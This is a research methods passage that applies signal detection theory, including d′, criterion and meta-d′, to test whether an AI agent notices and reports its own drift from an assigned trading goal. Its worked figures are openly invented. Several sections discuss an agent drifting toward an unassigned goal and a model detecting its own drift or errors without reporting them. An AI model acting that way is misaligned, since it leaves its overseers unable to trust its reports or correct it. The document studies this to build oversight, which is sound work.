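Twenty answers from copies of one run aren't independent, because any unusually obvious clue in that run appears in every copy. The analysis should therefore treat the copies as a group, much as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review recommendations, grouped all verdicts on the same item when it estimated its margins of error.

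### Hits, false alarms and caution

The hit rate H is the share of drifted runs that the model reports as drifted, and the false alarm rate F is the share of undrifted runs that it wrongly reports as drifted. Both rise if the model becomes more inclined to report drift in general. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) explains how to separate this inclination from the ability to tell the two kinds of run apart.

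Signal detection theory assumes that each run gives the model some amount of evidence that it has drifted. The amount varies from run to run, forming one bell curve for undrifted runs and another, further to the right, for drifted ones. The model says "drifted" when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between them:

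d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area below it. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

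A d′ of 0 means that the reports don't separate drifted from undrifted runs. A positive c means that the model needs a lot of evidence before it reports drift, and a negative c means that it needs little. *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates its scoring with a reviewer that rejects 99% of wrong recommendations and 58% of correct ones. These rates give a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −1.26, so the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones but is far too ready to object.

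The figures in this example are invented. An experimenter has 100 drifted runs and 100 undrifted ones. A self-caught report counts if it comes within a 20-step window, and the probe and the outside reader's question come at the end of that window.

| Type of report | Hits, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-caught | 20 | 2 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| Probe-caught | 70 | 10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
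| Outside reader | 72 | 10 | 1.86 | 0.35 |

For the self-caught reports, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05. The difference is 1.21, and their average with the sign reversed is 1.45.

The model reports 70% of drifted runs when asked and only 20% unprompted. Most of this gap comes from a stricter criterion for reporting drift rather than a weaker ability to detect it. If the model kept its sensitivity from the prompted condition (d′ = 1.81) but used its unprompted criterion (c = 1.45), its hit rate would be the share of a standard normal distribution below d′/2 − c = 1.81/2 − 1.45 = −0.55, which is 29%. The stricter criterion would therefore account for about 41 of the 50 percentage points, and lower sensitivity for the other nine.

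"Caution" describes these numbers but may not be their cause. A model that checked its work in only 29% of runs, but judged it exactly as it does when probed, would report about 20% of the drifted runs and 3% of the undrifted ones. Those figures nearly match the table, but they would come from rarely checking, not from caution. This difference matters a great deal to a user who wants to know whether models notice drift.

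The experimenter could separate the two explanations with further copies. In one set, the model would have to end every step with either "on task" or "drift", forcing it to check. In another, the instructions would say that missing drift is much worse than raising a false alarm. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, found that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium all shifted their criteria in the appropriate direction when told that one kind of answer carried a high risk. If the instructions about false alarms change the number of reports a lot, the model was probably noticing drift without reporting it. If only the forced check does, the model probably wasn't checking for drift on its own.

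The outside reader's d′ of 1.86 is slightly higher than the model's 1.81, so the model has no advantage in this example.

### How much the example can prove

Even 200 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If the two sets of reports were independent, the difference in sensitivity between probe-caught and self-caught reports would be 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.4, so it could be due to chance. The difference in criterion would be 1.07, with an interval from about 0.7 to 1.4, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

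The comparison with the outside reader is no more precise. The model's true d′ could be around half a unit higher or lower than the reader's. The experimenter would need roughly 800 drifted and 800 undrifted runs to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.3, or fewer if the model and the reader tended to misjudge the same runs. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times, which can reveal large changes in average drift but would be far too few for this comparison.

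A rate of 0% or 100% causes another problem, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of runs, so that no false alarms in 100 runs becomes 0.5 in 101. This correction should be applied to every condition, and it has a noticeable effect with samples this small. In the invented example, it lowers the self-caught d′ from 1.21 to 1.13.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally in drifted and undrifted runs. If it doesn't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. A single ability could even produce both the self-caught and probe-caught results if the evidence varied 1.77 times as much in undrifted runs as in drifted ones. That ratio is much larger than the 0.78 to 1.18 Cacioli found when comparing the spread of models' confidence in their wrong and right answers to factual questions. But nobody has measured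 the ratio for drift, so the experimenter should estimate hit and false alarm rates at several thresholds, using confidence ratings or different stated penalties for errors.

Using a single cut-off for drift also discards information. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models choose to act, plots how often a model says "yes" against a score for the strength of the evidence. An experimenter could likewise plot how often a model reports drift against the drift score. A steep curve would mean that the model distinguishes small drift from large drift well, and the score at which it says "drifted" half the time would be its threshold for reporting drift.

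Some hits will also be accidental. An agent might report drift because it is holding too much cash, when its actual drift is that it has been buying green stocks. *Beyond Accuracy* handles this by separately recording "right-reason" hits, in which the reviewer names the actual fault. The drift experiment could report the hit rate both with and without requiring a correct description of the departure.

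### Matching the time windows

A standing instruction gives the model a chance to raise a false alarm at every step, rather than once, as a probe does. A model that wrongly writes DRIFT at 1% of steps will do so at least once in 18% of 20-step windows and in 45% of 60-step runs. If the experimenter counted hits only in the 20 steps after drift began but counted false alarms over whole undrifted runs, the model would look much worse than it is. Counting a flag anywhere in a drifted run as a hit would make the model look better than it is, because some of those flags would come before the drift.

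The experimenter pairs each drifted run with an undrifted run. If drift begins at step 25 and the scoring window lasts 20 steps, the experimenter counts hits from step 25 to step 44 of the drifted run and false alarms over the same steps of the undrifted run. A model that flags at random will then have equal hit and false alarm rates on average, and a d′ of about 0.

Researchers who study perception use the same method. In *Optogenetic activation of visual thalamus generates artificial visual percepts*, animals had to respond to a target that could appear early or late in a trial. The researchers counted hits in trials with early targets and false alarms over the same period in trials whose targets had not yet appeared. *Detecting changes in dynamic and complex acoustic environments* counted a response within two seconds of a change in the sound as a hit, and measured false alarms over two-second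 windows without a change. It also calculated d′ separately for different times since the sound began. This would be useful for long runs too, since a model might become less sensitive to drift, or just report it more often, as its context fills up.

Matching drifted with undrifted windows still doesn't make self-caught and probe-caught reports fully comparable. Two false alarms in 100 windows of 20 steps are about one per thousand steps, so the model in the invented example has an even stricter threshold for reporting drift at any given step than its c of 1.45 suggests. For a fairer comparison, the experimenter could ask a copy of the model at the end of the window whether the work had left the assignment at any point in the last 20 steps. The experimenter could also give an outside reader the log one step at a time, with the same standing instruction to flag drift.

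Reporting delay is the number of steps between the onset of drift and the first correct report:

delay = step of first report − step of onset

The runs that the model never flagged have to stay in this calculation. Suppose that, out of 100 runs with drift, the model flagged 20 after a median of four steps, while in the other 80 the drift continued for at least 20 steps without a report. Quoting only the median would make the model look quick. A better summary is the share of drifted runs flagged within five, ten and 20 steps. The experimenter should also record when the model returns to its goal, because it may do so without reporting the drift. The reverse happened in the simulation in *Recognizing Mind Wandering*, where recognising a lapse didn't by itself bring attention back.

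### Does the model know when its reports are right?

The confidence ratings can also be used to test whether a model is less sure of the judgments it gets wrong. Two models might judge drift equally well, but one might be unsure in exactly the cases it gets wrong, while the other is equally confident about everything. A user of the first model could send the unsure cases to a person.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes between metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and metacognitive bias, a general tendency towards high or low confidence. Someone who rates every answer "unsure" out of modesty may still know which ones are right. Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy don't separate sensitivity from bias.

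Metacognitive sensitivity also depends on how well someone does the task. A person who is purely guessing can't know which guesses are right, because nothing distinguishes them. To allow for this, Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-d′. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the person actually gave. Dividing it by the person's real d′ gives their metacognitive efficiency:

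efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

If the model's probe answers had a d′ of 1.81 and its confidence ratings gave a meta-d′ of 1.27, its efficiency (meta-d′/d′) would be 0.70. On Fleming and Lau's interpretation, the model would have lost 30% of the evidence available for its verdicts by the time it rated its confidence. The ratio becomes erratic when d′ is close to zero, so it is unreliable if the model barely detects drift.

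Meta-d′ requires a choice between two answers, a confidence rating for each choice, and trials of both kinds. The drift probe meets these conditions. Self-caught reports don't, because a model that stays silent gives no confidence rating. The agent's ordinary work doesn't either. Cacioli used meta-d′ on open-ended factual questions in earlier versions of the study, then abandoned it because such questions offer no choice between two alternatives. The replacement works for any kind of answer:

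share of uncertainty removed = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, not the hit rate. I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether the answer is right. Cacioli found values from 0.15 to 0.30 for four small models on trivia questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as its confidence.

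Servajean and Servajean applied meta-d′ to three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. All three models had an efficiency between 0.5 and 1 on every task. They used at least 10,000 trials per model and task, which a drift experiment with hour-long runs could hardly match. A model's confidence in its judgement about a sentence may also be mostly unrelated to its confidence about its own drift.

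Knowing how far to trust the answer "on task" would be especially useful, because that answer stops a user from checking. Maniscalco and Lau describe a version of meta-d′ that scores the two answers separately. They warn that the two scores can appear to differ only because the evidence varies more in one kind of trial than in the other.

The ordinary d′ is still needed alongside these measures. In most psychology experiments, the first judgement is about a picture or a sound, and only the confidence rating is about the participant's own judgement. Here, the first judgement is already about the model's own work, so d′ measures how well the model detects drift. Meta-d′ measures how well its confidence ratings track whether those judgements are correct.

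### A version that uses the activations

With a downloadable model, the experimenter could give the model a leaning towards the wrong goal that leaves no trace in the text. The experimenter would start with a run that had stayed on task for 30 steps. The model would then process the last ten steps again, with every word unchanged, while the experimenter added a weak pattern for sustainability to its activations and slowly strengthened it. The experimenter would then stop adding the pattern and make several copies of the run.

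One copy would continue without being asked anything. If it bought more green stocks than copies of the same run without the pattern, the intervention would have created a real leaning. Another copy would be asked, "Which stocks are you inclined to buy next, and would they serve the assignment?" The question should not ask whether the work so far was on task, because the true answer is yes. An outside reader of the transcript could only guess which runs had been altered, so a model that answered better than the reader would be using something other than the text.

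The model might only be detecting that something is odd. To check, the experimenter could add patterns for an unrelated concept, such as volcanoes, and random patterns of the same size. The experimenter could also use a prompt to push the model towards sustainability without directly changing its activations, as in Singh and colleagues' "gaslight" condition. A model that can identify a leaning towards the wrong goal should report it under the sustainability pattern and the prompt, but not under the volcano pattern unless that pattern also changes what it buys.

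The experimenter could also train a classifier to recognise drift from the activations saved during ordinary runs. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) did something similar for mistakes. Given one wrong and one correct piece of reasoning, its classifier gave the wrong one the higher error score about 79% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple classifier that used only word counts. In 65% of the wrong cases, the model stated high confidence although the classifier indicated an error. We would expect this if the model held information about its mistakes without reporting it, but a careful reader could probably get much more from the text than word counts do. Trying to correct the reasoning by pushing the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a strong push made one model worse.

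A drift classifier would have to work on messages and companies that were not in its training data. Otherwise it might only be detecting complaints about pollution.

### What each pattern of results would mean

Before the runs begin, the experimenter should decide which results would support which conclusion, because with so many measures, it would be easy to find a favourable one afterwards.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it would support | What to rule out first |
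|---|---|---|
| All reports have a d′ near 0, and the activations contain no sign of drift either | No detection | Too few runs, an unclear goal, or a weak classifier |
| Reports have a d′ near 0, but a classifier finds drift in the activations, or the agent corrects itself silently | Detection without reporting | A classifier that responds to the messages; a return to the goal for unrelated reasons |
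| Probe-caught reports are accurate, but self-caught ones are rare | Detection when asked, with little reporting otherwise | A probe that reminds the model of its goal |
| The model and the outside reader do equally well, and both get worse when the clues in the text are removed | Text-based detection | A sample too small to reveal an advantage |
| The model beats every reader with the same text, including when only its activations have changed | Privileged access | A reader that had less to read, or a model that reports any disturbance |

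A classifier's success is weaker evidence of detection than silent correction is, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. To support the second conclusion, the experimenter should also suppress the pattern the classifier found and see whether the agent becomes less likely to return to its goal.

The invented example fits both the third and fourth patterns, which are compatible because the model could detect drift by rereading its log when asked but rarely reread it otherwise. The model and the reader scored equally, but that doesn't prove they used the same clues. The experimenter could check which runs each missed, then remove a telling phrase such as "our need to pivot" from the log and ask both again. If they missed mostly the same runs and lost the same amount of accuracy after the edit, they were probably relying on the same text.

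Showing that a model has privileged access would require the activation-level test as well as a better score than a fresh copy gets on ordinary runs. The copy reads the log as someone else's document, and models often judge the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them. The original could therefore score higher or lower than the copy without knowing anything the copy didn't.

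The patterns may also vary with the kind of drift. A model might flag a sudden switch to green stocks, miss a slow one, and report a planted leaning only at strengths that already affect its trades. Averaging these results would give a middling d′ that describes none of them, so each kind of drift needs its own hit and false alarm rates.
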